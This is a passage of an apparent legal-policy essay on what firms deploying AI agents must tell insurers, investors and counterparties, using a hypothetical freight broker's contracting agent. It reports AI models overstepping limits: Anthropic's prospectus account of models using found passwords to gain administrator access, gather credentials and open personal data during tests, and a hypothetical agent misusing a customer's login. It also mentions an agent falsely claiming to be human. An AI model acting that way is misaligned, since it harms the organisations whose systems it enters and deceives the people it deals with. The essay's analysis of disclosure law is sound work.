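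The duty applies before the contract begins, and again when the parties vary it, but then only to changes in the risk that are relevant to the variation. Hill Dickinson's *Breach of duty of fair presentation of risk leads to avoidance* (2026), another account of *Cometsambre*, notes that each renewal is a new contract with a fresh duty. If the broker adopts an agent two months into an annual policy, or raises an existing agent's signing limit, the insurer may therefore wait ten months to hear about it. However, if management had already approved a plan to adopt the agent when it bought the policy, that plan could be a material circumstance. An insurer can also write a clause that requires notice of new agents during the year, and for agents this may matter more than any refinement of the duty at renewal.

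### Application questions

American insurers mostly rely on the questions in their application forms. The details vary by state, but outside marine insurance an applicant generally has no duty to volunteer information the form does not ask for, unless the applicant is fraudulently concealing it. If the applicant gives a false answer on an important point, the insurer can ask a court to rescind the policy, which has the same effect as avoidance.

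*Travelers v International Control Services* (2022) is an example from cyber insurance. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, bought a policy from Travelers that April and later suffered a ransomware attack. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* reports that the form asked whether ICS required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) for administrative or privileged access, and that ICS answered yes. After investigating the attack, Travelers concluded that ICS had not been using multi-factor authentication to protect its servers. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers went to court in July, arguing that it would never have issued the policy had it known this.

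The court never ruled on that argument. In August the two companies agreed to rescind the policy from its inception, leaving no cover for past, present or future claims (Insurance Journal, 2022). The case therefore sets no precedent on how precise an answer must be, but it shows how much can depend on one word in a form. A freight broker asked whether a person approves its AI agents' decisions could easily answer yes with one agent in mind, while another was signing contracts without approval.

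British insurers also ask questions, and an insurer that words one badly can lose its right to information that the general duty would have given it. Simmons & Simmons describe *Clarendon Dental Spa v Aviva*, a 2025 decision about a form that asked whether the business or its partners or directors had been insolvent. The court read the question as referring to current partners and directors, and held that by asking it the insurer had waived disclosure of other people's insolvencies. If an insurer asked a freight broker only whether it uses generative AI to produce marketing material, the broker could argue that the insurer had shown no interest in agents that sign contracts. A similar argument failed in *Cometsambre*, but there the dealer's own insurance broker had written the questionnaire, so its omissions were not evidence of what the insurer wanted to know.

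Some underwriters now ask about AI at renewal. Useful questions about agents would cover what they can do without approval, what systems they can enter, whether they have ever exceeded their permissions, and how the applicant looked for them.

### Exclusions and express cover

Insurers that do not want to assess agents can refuse to cover them. Many older policies neither mention nor exclude AI, which insurers call "silent AI". Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies, while another excludes only personal and advertising injury. The freight broker's agent writes messages and contracts, so it would probably count as generative AI. But its most likely failures are bad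 bargains, which a general liability policy would rarely cover even without an exclusion.

Exclusions in professional liability policies matter more to such a firm. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. By November 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) had reported that AI exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and that most clients had not checked their cover. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding wording that expressly covers AI, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions.

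Some insurers also sell specialist cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling a policy for AI errors in 2025, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. That year the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also began combining insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard. An applicant for this kind of policy has to disclose a great deal about its agent, because the agent is what it wants to insure.

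If a policy excludes every loss connected with AI, facts about the agent should make little difference to the policy's price. Those facts are then unlikely to be material, and the insurer has little reason to ask for them, so disclosing them serves little purpose.

Few exclusions are that clear, however. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what the new ones cover. The phrase in the title is hard to apply when both an agent and people contribute to a loss. Suppose the contracting agent books an unsuitable truck, a dispatcher confirms the booking, and the driver then damages the cargo. The insurer could say that the loss arose out of AI, and the broker that it arose out of bad driving. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real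 confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions. Marsh earns money by arranging cover, but the risk of confusion seems real. A firm that describes its agents before it buys the policy can at least negotiate which of them the exclusion applies to.

A broad exclusion can also be much harsher than the 2015 Act for a firm that does not know about its own agent. An innocent failure to disclose the sales team's agent might cost the English broker a third of its claim, while an exclusion for any use of AI would cost it the whole claim, however carefully management had searched. If the broker knows about the exclusion, it should have a stronger reason to find the agent and control it. The exclusion also leaves the loss with the broker's shareholders, or with a haulier if the broker cannot pay, so they have more reason to want the information that the insurer no longer needs.

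### Whether insurers make their customers safer

An insurer that knows about an agent could do some of a regulator's work by basing its price, or whether it offers cover, on how tightly the firm controls the agent. Cyber insurance gives some idea of whether insurers would do this, because cyber insurers also faced a new and changing technical risk with little claims history.

Cyber insurers' early record of pricing security was poor. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, studied the policies, application forms and pricing rules that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate. Others adjusted the price for the firm's size or industry, and only the more sophisticated ones also used the applicant's answers about its security. Where the answers did not affect the price, a firm could not lower its premium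 by improving its security.

Insurers became more demanding once ransomware started to cost them money. *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place* (Mott et al., 2023), which draws on interviews with people in insurance and incident response, describes insurers tightening their security requirements for cover. Travelers' insistence on multi-factor authentication is an example. Some applicants presumably installed it to get a policy, which is the effect supporters of insurance as regulation hope for. But answering the question did not make ICS safer. Travelers discovered the problem only after the attack, when it was too late to protect the servers, although the answer could still save the insurer money.

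Abraham and Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that legal scholars have greatly overstated how far insurance reduces risk, rather than spreading it and paying for losses. Competition is one reason to share their doubts. An insurer that spends heavily to learn which controls work for AI agents cannot easily keep its findings secret, because it has to put the controls in its application form, where rivals can copy them. It may also lose customers to an insurer that asks fewer questions. And an insurer can stay profitable without making anyone safer if it prices the average risk correctly or excludes the worst risks.

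Insurers may not yet know which controls to demand for agents. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) interviewed Erin Kenneally, who said that standard cyber controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells underwriters evidence about AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the claim, and the figure depends on which incidents were recorded. Still, it is plausible that standard controls often don't help, since a second proof of identity at login does little to stop an agent from misusing valid access it already has.

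Incident details would help insurers learn, and the 2015 Act entitles them to many of those details at renewal. They may still receive little information, partly because lawyers often control the investigation after an incident. An insurer that tests an agent before covering it, and again when the model or its permissions change, depends less on what the deployer chooses to record. But testing adds a cost to every policy, and for a small freight broker that cost could easily exceed the premium.

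## Telling investors: risk factors and material events

If an insurer refuses to cover losses caused by AI agents, the losses usually fall on the deployer's shareholders. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, requires listed companies to describe their main risks to shareholders and to report certain events promptly. Under the SEC's general rules on risk, a company has to mention an agent only if the agent matters enough to investors, or if omitting it would make the company's other statements misleading.

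### Risk factors

A risk factor is an entry in a listed company's filings describing something that makes its shares risky. Corporate Compliance Insights traces these entries to 1964, when the SEC advised companies selling "speculative" securities to summarise the main dangers in a few short paragraphs. The SEC required such summaries for all offerings in 1982 and extended the requirement to annual and quarterly reports in 2005.

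The current rule is Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's code for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements. A company must discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky, and explain how each one affects the company or its shares. FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors* adds that the discussion must be in plain English. The rule discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company, and requires any they do list to go at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". A warning that AI systems can make mistakes belongs there. A freight broker would inform investors better by disclosing that its agent signs contracts of up to $50,000 without approval.

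Until 2020, the rule required companies to disclose the "most significant" risk factors. The SEC changed this to "material" factors so that companies would focus on what reasonable investors care about. It expected the entries to become more tailored and perhaps shorter, as quoted in the National Law Review.

Many deployers fall outside the rule, because private companies have no such duty and the SEC lets smaller listed companies leave risk factors out of their annual reports. Suppose, though, that the broker has grown and listed its shares, and now has a market value of 400 million dollars.

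### What is material to an investor

The Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries v Northway* (1976), a case about what a company had to tell shareholders before a vote. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The Court also described a material fact as one whose disclosure would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

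*Basic v Levinson* (1988) extended the test to decisions about buying and selling shares. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied merger talks that were under way. Nobody could have known at the time whether the talks would succeed, so the Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. The figures below apply this rule to three things the broker's agent might do in a year.

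| Event | Chance | Loss to shareholders | Expected loss to shareholders | Loss left with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent signs a batch of bad contracts | 20% | $500,000 | $100,000 | None |
| The agent misuses a customer's credentials and the broker's largest customer leaves | 2% | $100 million | $2 million | None |
| The agent leaks hauliers' bank details and thieves use them | 2% | $5 million | $100,000 | $25 million |

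The Court refused to set a numerical cut-off. Investors would probably want to know about a 2% chance of losing a quarter of the company's value. They would probably not care much about the bad contracts, even though those are ten times as likely.

This test is harder to meet than the prudent-insurer test in British insurance law. The agent's stray login is probably material to the broker's insurer, but it is unlikely to be material to investors unless it puts an important customer at risk.

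### Harm to people who own no shares

In the third row, thieves take 30 million dollars from the hauliers, but the broker has to repay only 5 million because most of the hauliers cannot trace the theft to the broker's agent. The expected loss to shareholders is 100,000 dollars, the same as for the bad contracts, while the expected loss to everyone, including shareholders, is 600,000 dollars. An investor deciding whether to buy the shares has no financial reason to care about the difference, so a deployment that seriously endangers outsiders can be immaterial.

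The gap is wider for larger companies. If a company worth 400 billion dollars caused the same leak and repaid the hauliers in full, it would lose less than 0.01% of its value. The largest deployers can therefore do the most damage to other people before it becomes material to their shareholders.

In 1999 the SEC's staff warned companies that a small misstatement in their accounts can still be material for qualitative reasons. By the same reasoning, a minor leak might be material because it shows that managers have lost control of their systems. Harm to outsiders may also hurt shareholders through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. But the company will then describe that harm as a loss to itself, and it will face no such loss from victims who never find out what happened to them.

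### The four-day report

Between regular reports, a listed company must announce certain events on Form 8-K. Item 1.05, which took effect in December 2023, covers material cybersecurity incidents. After discovering an incident, the company must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material, and if so, report it within four business days of that decision. The report describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. The attorney general can allow a delay for national security or public safety.

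This is much faster than waiting for an insurance renewal, but the rule fits agents badly. It covers unauthorised events that endanger the company's information systems or the information in them. When the broker's agent logged in to a customer's system, it mainly endangered the customer's system, not the broker's. The SEC's definition includes systems that a company uses but doesn't own, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the customer's system counts as the broker's. If the customer is also a listed company, it may have to tell investors instead, but only if the intrusion is material to the customer.

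An agent that stays within its permissions can do more harm to shareholders without triggering Item 1.05. If the contracting agent lost 20 million dollars on contracts it had authority to sign, nothing unauthorised would have happened to any computer system. The broker's investors might not hear about the loss until the next quarterly report, unless the broker chose to announce it earlier.

### What silence costs

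A listed company that breaks a disclosure rule is not automatically liable to its shareholders, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Macquarie Infrastructure v Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie's terminals stored high-sulphur fuel oil, among other products. The United Nations shipping agency had adopted a limit on sulphur in ships' fuel that threatened demand for the oil, but Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its filings. In February 2018 it announced a fall in storage contracts, and its share price dropped by about 41%.

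Moab, an investment fund, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), the main anti-fraud rule for securities, which forbids untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. The Court held unanimously that the rule does not cover "pure omissions", in which a company says nothing and the circumstances give its silence no particular meaning. Half-truths remain unlawful. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

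If the broker's annual report does not mention agents and the contracting agent then causes a large loss, shareholders cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over the omission alone, even if Item 105 required disclosure. The SEC can still enforce its own rules, but it has limited staff and thousands of companies to watch. Shareholders have a much better claim if the report states that experienced employees approve the broker's contracts. They would still have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, which would be difficult if senior management did not know about the agent.

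The law is stricter when a company sells new shares to the public. The company must file a registration statement, and section 11 of the Securities Act 1933 lets buyers of those shares sue if the statement omits a material fact that the rules required. Buyers need not show intent, and the company cannot defend itself by showing that it acted carefully. Directors and the banks that underwrite the sale can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably. A bank about to sell the broker's shares therefore has good reason to ask the sales team what software it runs.

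### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before its initial public offering. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document. SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, had devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors. Anthropic warned that as AI systems become more autonomous they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." It added that a serious incident involving another company's model could also hurt its business, through public backlash and new regulation.

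In a version of its prospectus that journalists saw in September, Anthropic told investors that customers and users might bring claims over what rogue agents do, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, the prospectus also said that an agent with deep access to a customer's systems could delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. The limits on liability in Anthropic's contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate" against the resulting claims. Anthropic also considered it unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service, and when they legally bind whoever deployed it.

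The question of when an agent binds its deployer matters at least as much to deployers as to Anthropic. If the broker's agent signs a ruinous haulage contract, the broker's loss depends on whether that contract binds the broker. An investor in the broker might find this risk in a developer's prospectus but not in the broker's own filings.

Anthropic also reported past incidents. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes the company's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade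 oversight.

The broker's shareholders would never hear about this kind of event under the ordinary rules. A description of it is more informative than a general warning because it covers an actual failure and how far it went. To judge how likely a repeat is, an investor would also need to know how many tests the company ran and how often agents do the same thing when customers use them.

Mills calls Anthropic's S-1 an unusually candid warning, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Both views are defensible, since a company can list a great many risks and still describe the worst ones mildly. Mowshowitz also describes such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate with a few parts that matter, so investors have to find those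 parts themselves.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects instead that the prospectus presents harms as possible costs to Anthropic and does not mention the worker who loses skills by relying on AI or the person whom an algorithm wrongly accuses of fraud. Chakravorti runs a register of such harms and compared the prospectus with it, so he was looking for these gaps. His point still follows from the legal test, because Item 105 would have required Anthropic to include the missing cases only if they were material to its shareholders.

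Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. Delaware law requires such a company to report periodically on how it has served those people, but the report goes to the stockholders. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

Few deployers will write anything like this prospectus. Section 11 gives a company selling shares a strong reason to mention everything, and Anthropic also wins business customers by emphasising safety. Even Anthropic warns, in a passage Chakravorti quotes, that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation."

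### Warnings about things that have already happened

Companies also write risk factors to protect themselves. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour, which protects companies from some liability for forward-looking statements such as forecasts and plans. Investors cannot successfully sue over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company labelled it as a forecast and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could cause a different result. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, risk factors serve as those cautionary statements and also support an older defence from case law, under which a projection with a suitable warning "bespeaks caution".

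If the broker forecasts that its agents will cut costs by 10%, it can protect itself by warning that the agents may sign unprofitable contracts. It gets no protection for a false statement about the present or the past, such as a claim that its agents have never exceeded their permissions. The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act. It also excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not rely on it for the forecasts in its first prospectus and would have needed the older defence.

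A risk warning can mislead if the company describes something as a possibility after it has happened. In 2018 Google found a software fault that had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users of its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors described data breaches as something that could happen. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allowed a shareholder lawsuit over these reports to continue, reasoning that a warning can mislead investors if it does not alert them that the risk may already have materialised. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

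The same court went further in 2023, in a case against Facebook. The company's 2016 annual report warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business, but did not say that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already improperly obtained many users' data. Facebook argued that this had not yet harmed its business when it filed the report, but the court allowed the claim to proceed because the improper access had already occurred. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

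Other courts have been more lenient. In *Bondali v Yum! Brands* (2015), the Sixth Circuit reasoned that investors are unlikely to infer anything about a company's current operations from a statement about future harm. That decision is not binding precedent, but it shows that a company's exposure can depend on where investors sue.

If the listed broker warns that its automated systems "might" exceed their permissions, the warning could be misleading under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, because they had already done so in the earlier login. Shareholders would still have to show that the login was material and that the company knew about it or was reckless. The broker could reduce the risk by writing that its systems "have exceeded and may again exceed" their permissions. This is true, but investors would not learn how often it had happened. Combined with *Macquarie*, the two decisions also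 create an awkward incentive to say nothing, because if the broker doubts that its agents are material, leaving them out may be safer than describing them incompletely.

### How many companies mention AI

The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* reports that 12% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk in 2023 and 72% did in 2025, based on annual reports available by 15 August of that year. The most common concern was damage to reputation, which 38% of companies cited. Only six companies raised legal questions in the category that includes liability for harm caused by autonomous systems. The use of agents has spread since then, so a new count would probably be higher.

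Smaller companies are less likely to mention AI among their risk factors. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched about 7,000 annual reports a year for words such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers checked 385 matches by hand, and only two had nothing to do with AI.

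Disclosure in Britain also differs by company size. Jaworski and Sutton found that companies on London's Main Market disclosed AI risks at nine times the rate of those on AIM, its market for smaller companies. Data infrastructure companies disclosed AI risks at a notably low rate, although they disclosed AI adoption at about the average rate.

It is hard to tell from these counts who uses agents. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 26% of American companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. Some of these companies may worry mainly about competitors or criminals using AI. Others may use AI themselves but not think it worth describing as part of their business. An investor often cannot tell which is the case from the risk factor alone.

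The Maastricht researchers classified 444 sentences from 50 companies by hand. Legal and competitive risks were the most common subjects. The researchers concluded that many entries were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risk. The sample included the ten largest American technology companies and 20 that had mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. It therefore gives a good idea of the range of entries, but not a reliable estimate of how many companies write generic ones.

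Jaworski and Sutton's results suggest that AI disclosure does not improve much as it becomes more common. The number of British reports that mention AI as a risk has grown, but the share of them with substantive detail has stayed near 10%. However, Jaworski and Sutton rated most of the rest as moderate rather than boilerplate, so it would be unfair to dismiss them all as empty.

### Do investors learn anything?

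Risk factors can be useful despite their reputation as boilerplate. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, studied annual reports from the years after the SEC's 2005 rule. Companies that faced greater risk wrote more about risk, and those that faced a particular kind of risk gave it more space, which suggests that the disclosures were not pure boilerplate. Share prices also responded to them.

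Detail seems to matter too. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu used software to measure how specific risk factors were, based on the proportion of names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money in the text. The market reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors, and financial analysts were better able to assess the companies' risks. The broker's risk factors would rate as more specific if they included its 50,000-dollar signing limit, but not if they added a sentence about unexpected outcomes from emerging technologies.

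Both studies report associations. A company with important news may write more specifically and also move the market more, so the studies can only partly separate the effect of specific wording from the effect of the news itself. The results also predate AI agents. Analysts may know how a fall in oil prices affects an airline but have no comparable way to interpret an agent's permissions.

Companies have a legal reason to write at length anyway. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) found that courts and SEC reviewers were less likely to criticise longer and more boilerplate risk factors as inadequate. This may be partly justified, because a longer list is more likely to include the risk that later materialised. But a lawyer who knows this result has little reason to advise the broker to replace ten pages of general warnings with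 one precise paragraph about its agent.

### Proposals for AI rules

In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress set up to advise the agency on investors' interests, proposed disclosures on AI. Companies would define "artificial intelligence" and describe any board oversight of its use. They would also report separately on how AI affects their internal operations and their dealings with consumers, where those effects are material. These disclosures would make companies easier to compare, and may lead boards that don't oversee AI to start doing so. But the proposal would reveal few of the deployments that mainly endanger people outside the company, because it keeps the materiality test for AI's effects.

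SEC chair Paul Atkins opposed new AI requirements, arguing that existing rules already cover AI's material effects. Those rules give the SEC some power over false claims about autonomy. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation, which sold AI order-taking to drive-through restaurants, had misled investors by claiming that its product removed the need for human order-takers. In fact, staff had helped with most orders. But the SEC could act against Presto because the company had exaggerated its product's autonomy, and a company that hides an autonomous agent makes no such false claim.

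Since then Atkins has pushed for less disclosure overall. His *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) opened a review of the whole regulation and asked for comments by 13 April on how to obtain material information without requiring immaterial information. He has put the cost of filing annual reports at 2.7 billion dollars a year. Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) quotes him arguing that companies should not have to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency to guard against hindsight litigation". In a speech in February 2026, he recalled that regulators in 2005 had expected risk factors to take up two or three pages, and he raised the idea of a safe harbour for them. Foley & Lardner asks in *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) whether this could mean softer enforcement.

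Shorter lists of risk factors might help investors in companies that use agents. If companies could safely drop the general warning that AI makes mistakes, the remaining entries would stand out more. The SEC already hoped for this when it changed Item 105 in 2020. Atkins's complaint six years later suggests that asking for brevity has little effect while long lists provide legal protection. A safe harbour addresses that incentive more directly. But a company might also leave out its own agent by treating it as part of a general technological trend. To prevent this, the SEC could limit the protection to risks that a company shares with most others and deny it for facts about the company's own systems, including past incidents.

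Experience with cybersecurity gives both sides some support. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues review earlier studies which found that companies wrote more about cyber risk after the SEC issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the quality improved. The same paper cites evidence that companies underreported climate risks until regulators intervened. More guidance on AI would therefore probably lead companies to write more, but improving the quality of their disclosures might take a rule that requires particular facts.

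Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" for Anthropic, covering harms to people other than shareholders. It would include who checks the AI and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. A deployer could answer the same questions about its own agents. The freight broker, for example, would have to disclose that nobody checks a contract below 50,000 dollars before the agent signs it.

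Congress has used securities filings before to protect people other than investors. Since 2010, listed mine operators have had to report safety violations in their filings, even when the violations are not material to investors. A similar rule for AI agents would probably need a new law, because the SEC usually justifies disclosure rules by saying that investors need the information. The rule could also be challenged under the First Amendment. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down, on free speech grounds, part of a rule that made companies say whether their products had been found free of minerals that finance conflict in central Africa. A requirement to report plain facts, such as what an agent is allowed to sign, would be easier to defend than one that made a company describe its own product as dangerous.

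## Telling the other side of a deal

A haulier that loses money because of a freight broker's AI agent gets little help from the broker's securities filings, which are written for shareholders. Ordinary contract law does not help much either, because it lets each side of a deal keep most of what it knows to itself.

### When contract law allows silence

In *Laidlaw v Organ* (1817), a New Orleans merchant learned that the War of 1812 was over and bought tobacco before the seller heard the news, which was about to raise the price. The US Supreme Court held that the buyer did not have to share the news but must not mislead the seller. Similarly, in *Smith v Hughes* (1871), English judges held that a seller of oats did not have to correct a buyer who wrongly thought the oats were old, provided the seller had not caused the mistake.

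The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, lists situations in which silence counts as a false statement. A party must speak up if its own earlier statement would otherwise mislead, if fair dealing requires it to correct the other side's mistake about a basic assumption of the deal, or if a relationship of trust entitles the other side to know.

The rule on misleading statements applies if the broker's website promises that an experienced dispatcher handles every load. The agent could also make a false statement by itself. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. If the broker's agent tells a haulier that it is human, the broker can no longer rely on its right to stay silent.

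A haulier that merely assumes it is dealing with a person has a weaker case. The price, the route and the company that has to pay are the same either way, so a court would probably not treat the assumption as basic to the deal. Its case would be stronger if human judgement mattered to the job, for example if it had asked somebody to check the height of the bridges on the route.

The agent may also notice that a haulier has mistyped a price, such as $400 instead of $4,000. If a clerk saw the error and accepted anyway, the broker probably couldn't hold the haulier to the price. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known when writing the software. That approach worked because the programs always responded to the same input in the same way. Nobody at the broker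 decided in advance how its agent would respond to a mistyped price, so it is unclear whose knowledge a court should examine.

The broker and the haulier bargain at arm's length, so the rule on trust does not help the haulier. It could help a client whose lawyer or financial adviser handed the client's affairs to an AI agent.

French law requires more disclosure than the common law. Since 2016 the Civil Code has required a party to share information that it knows is decisive for the other's consent, if the other is legitimately unaware of it. A French haulier would still have to show that its consent depended on whether it was negotiating with a person. Kronman's theory would support a duty to reveal the agent, because the broker knows about it without effort or expense, but the common law imposes no such general duty.

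### What a haulier needs to know

A deployment notice combines a machine notice (that an AI agent is acting), an authority notice (what the agent may agree to) and a responsibility notice (who is responsible for the agent).

Suppose the agent offers a haulier a load 300 miles away, and in 2% of such bookings there is no cargo at the pickup point. A wasted trip costs $900, so the expected loss is $18 per booking. If a phone call to confirm costs $5 of the driver's time, it is worth making if it would catch at least 28% of the bad bookings. A notice that the agent is a machine might prompt the driver to call, but the call is useless unless somebody at the broker can check.

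An authority notice matters if the broker later tries to escape the contract. A firm can be bound by a deal that its representative had no authority to make, if the firm's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe the representative had that authority. Courts are still working out how such principles apply to software, so a haulier would rather not depend on them. The haulier only needs confirmation that this contract is within the agent's signing limit. Leaving out the limit itself, $50,000, would also keep the broker's bargaining range private.

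The haulier probably needs the responsibility notice most. Under the common law, a human representative who negotiates without revealing that they act for somebody else is personally liable on the contract, so the other side can at least sue the representative. The haulier can't sue an AI agent, and if it doesn't know which company is behind the messages, it doesn't know whom to call when the pickup address is wrong or whom to bill when the job is done. In most haulage deals the contract will name the broker, but the haulier may still not know which person there can correct the agent's mistakes.

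### The EU's rule for agents

Lawmakers have concentrated on making sure people are told when they are dealing with a machine. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to agents that make bookings, manage correspondence or negotiate contracts. Under the guidelines, such an agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will interact with people should instruct it to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

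This comes close to requiring a responsibility notice, but it may not survive a legal challenge. Article 50(1) itself mentions only interaction with an AI system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also don't require the agent to disclose the limits of its authority.

The European Commission accepts a label at the top of an agent's email as notice, but not a sentence in the terms and conditions or a description of the agent as an "assistant". Providers may skip the notice if an average person from the expected audience would have almost no doubt that the other party is a machine. Messages that an employee properly reviews and sends need no notice. The duty still applies if an employee could step in but doesn't, so the contracting agent would have to identify itself.

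Article 50(1) places the duty on the provider, not the deployer. A broker that rents its agent therefore has no duty under the article, even though it decides what the agent may sign. The broker becomes a provider if it develops the agent in-house and puts it into service under its own name. It may also become one if it modifies somebody else's system, for example by training it on new data, and uses the result under its own name.

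Providers that break the rule face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A haulier who never received a notice can complain to the regulator, but the Act doesn't cancel the haulier's contract.

Businesses get some protection from Article 50(1), because the guidelines cover a person who acts for a company, such as a haulier's dispatcher. They get less from the rest of EU law, because the directives on unfair commercial practices and consumer contracts protect consumers. A haulier acting in the course of its trade is not a consumer, even if it is one person with one truck. The directives forbid misleading omissions and require traders to describe the main characteristics of what they sell. The European Commission notes that these duties apply even where the use of AI is obvious.

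If the haulier uses an agent too, even Article 50(1) may not apply. The guidelines exclude exchanges between AI systems whose outputs are not intended to reach a person. Two agents could settle the price, route and date without either side being told that it is dealing with an AI, though someone may eventually read the contract.

### American bot laws and international model rules

American states have passed several narrower laws. According to figures quoted by the AI Disclosures Project, by July 2024 legislators in 15 states had considered at least 40 measures on AI disclosure in the two-year period then under way, and five states had enacted some.

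California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity, in order to deceive them and encourage a sale or influence a vote. The law defines "person" to include companies, so it could protect a haulier. But the haulier would have to prove intent. The law also applies to bots on public-facing websites and applications, so an agent that negotiates by private email may fall outside it.

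The disclosure laws in Utah and Maine protect only consumers. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, generally requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to say so when the customer clearly asks. Stricter rules apply to licensed professions in high-risk dealings. Maine's 2025 law requires notice when a reasonable consumer might otherwise think they were dealing with a human.

| Rule | Who must ensure notice | Whom it protects | Machine | Authority | Responsible party |
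|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) with guidelines | Provider | People, including those acting for a company | Yes | No | Yes, under the guidelines |
| California | User of the bot | People and companies | If the user intends to deceive | No | No |
| Utah | Business using the AI | Consumers | Usually on request | No | No |
| Maine | Business using the AI | Consumers | If a consumer might be misled | No | No |

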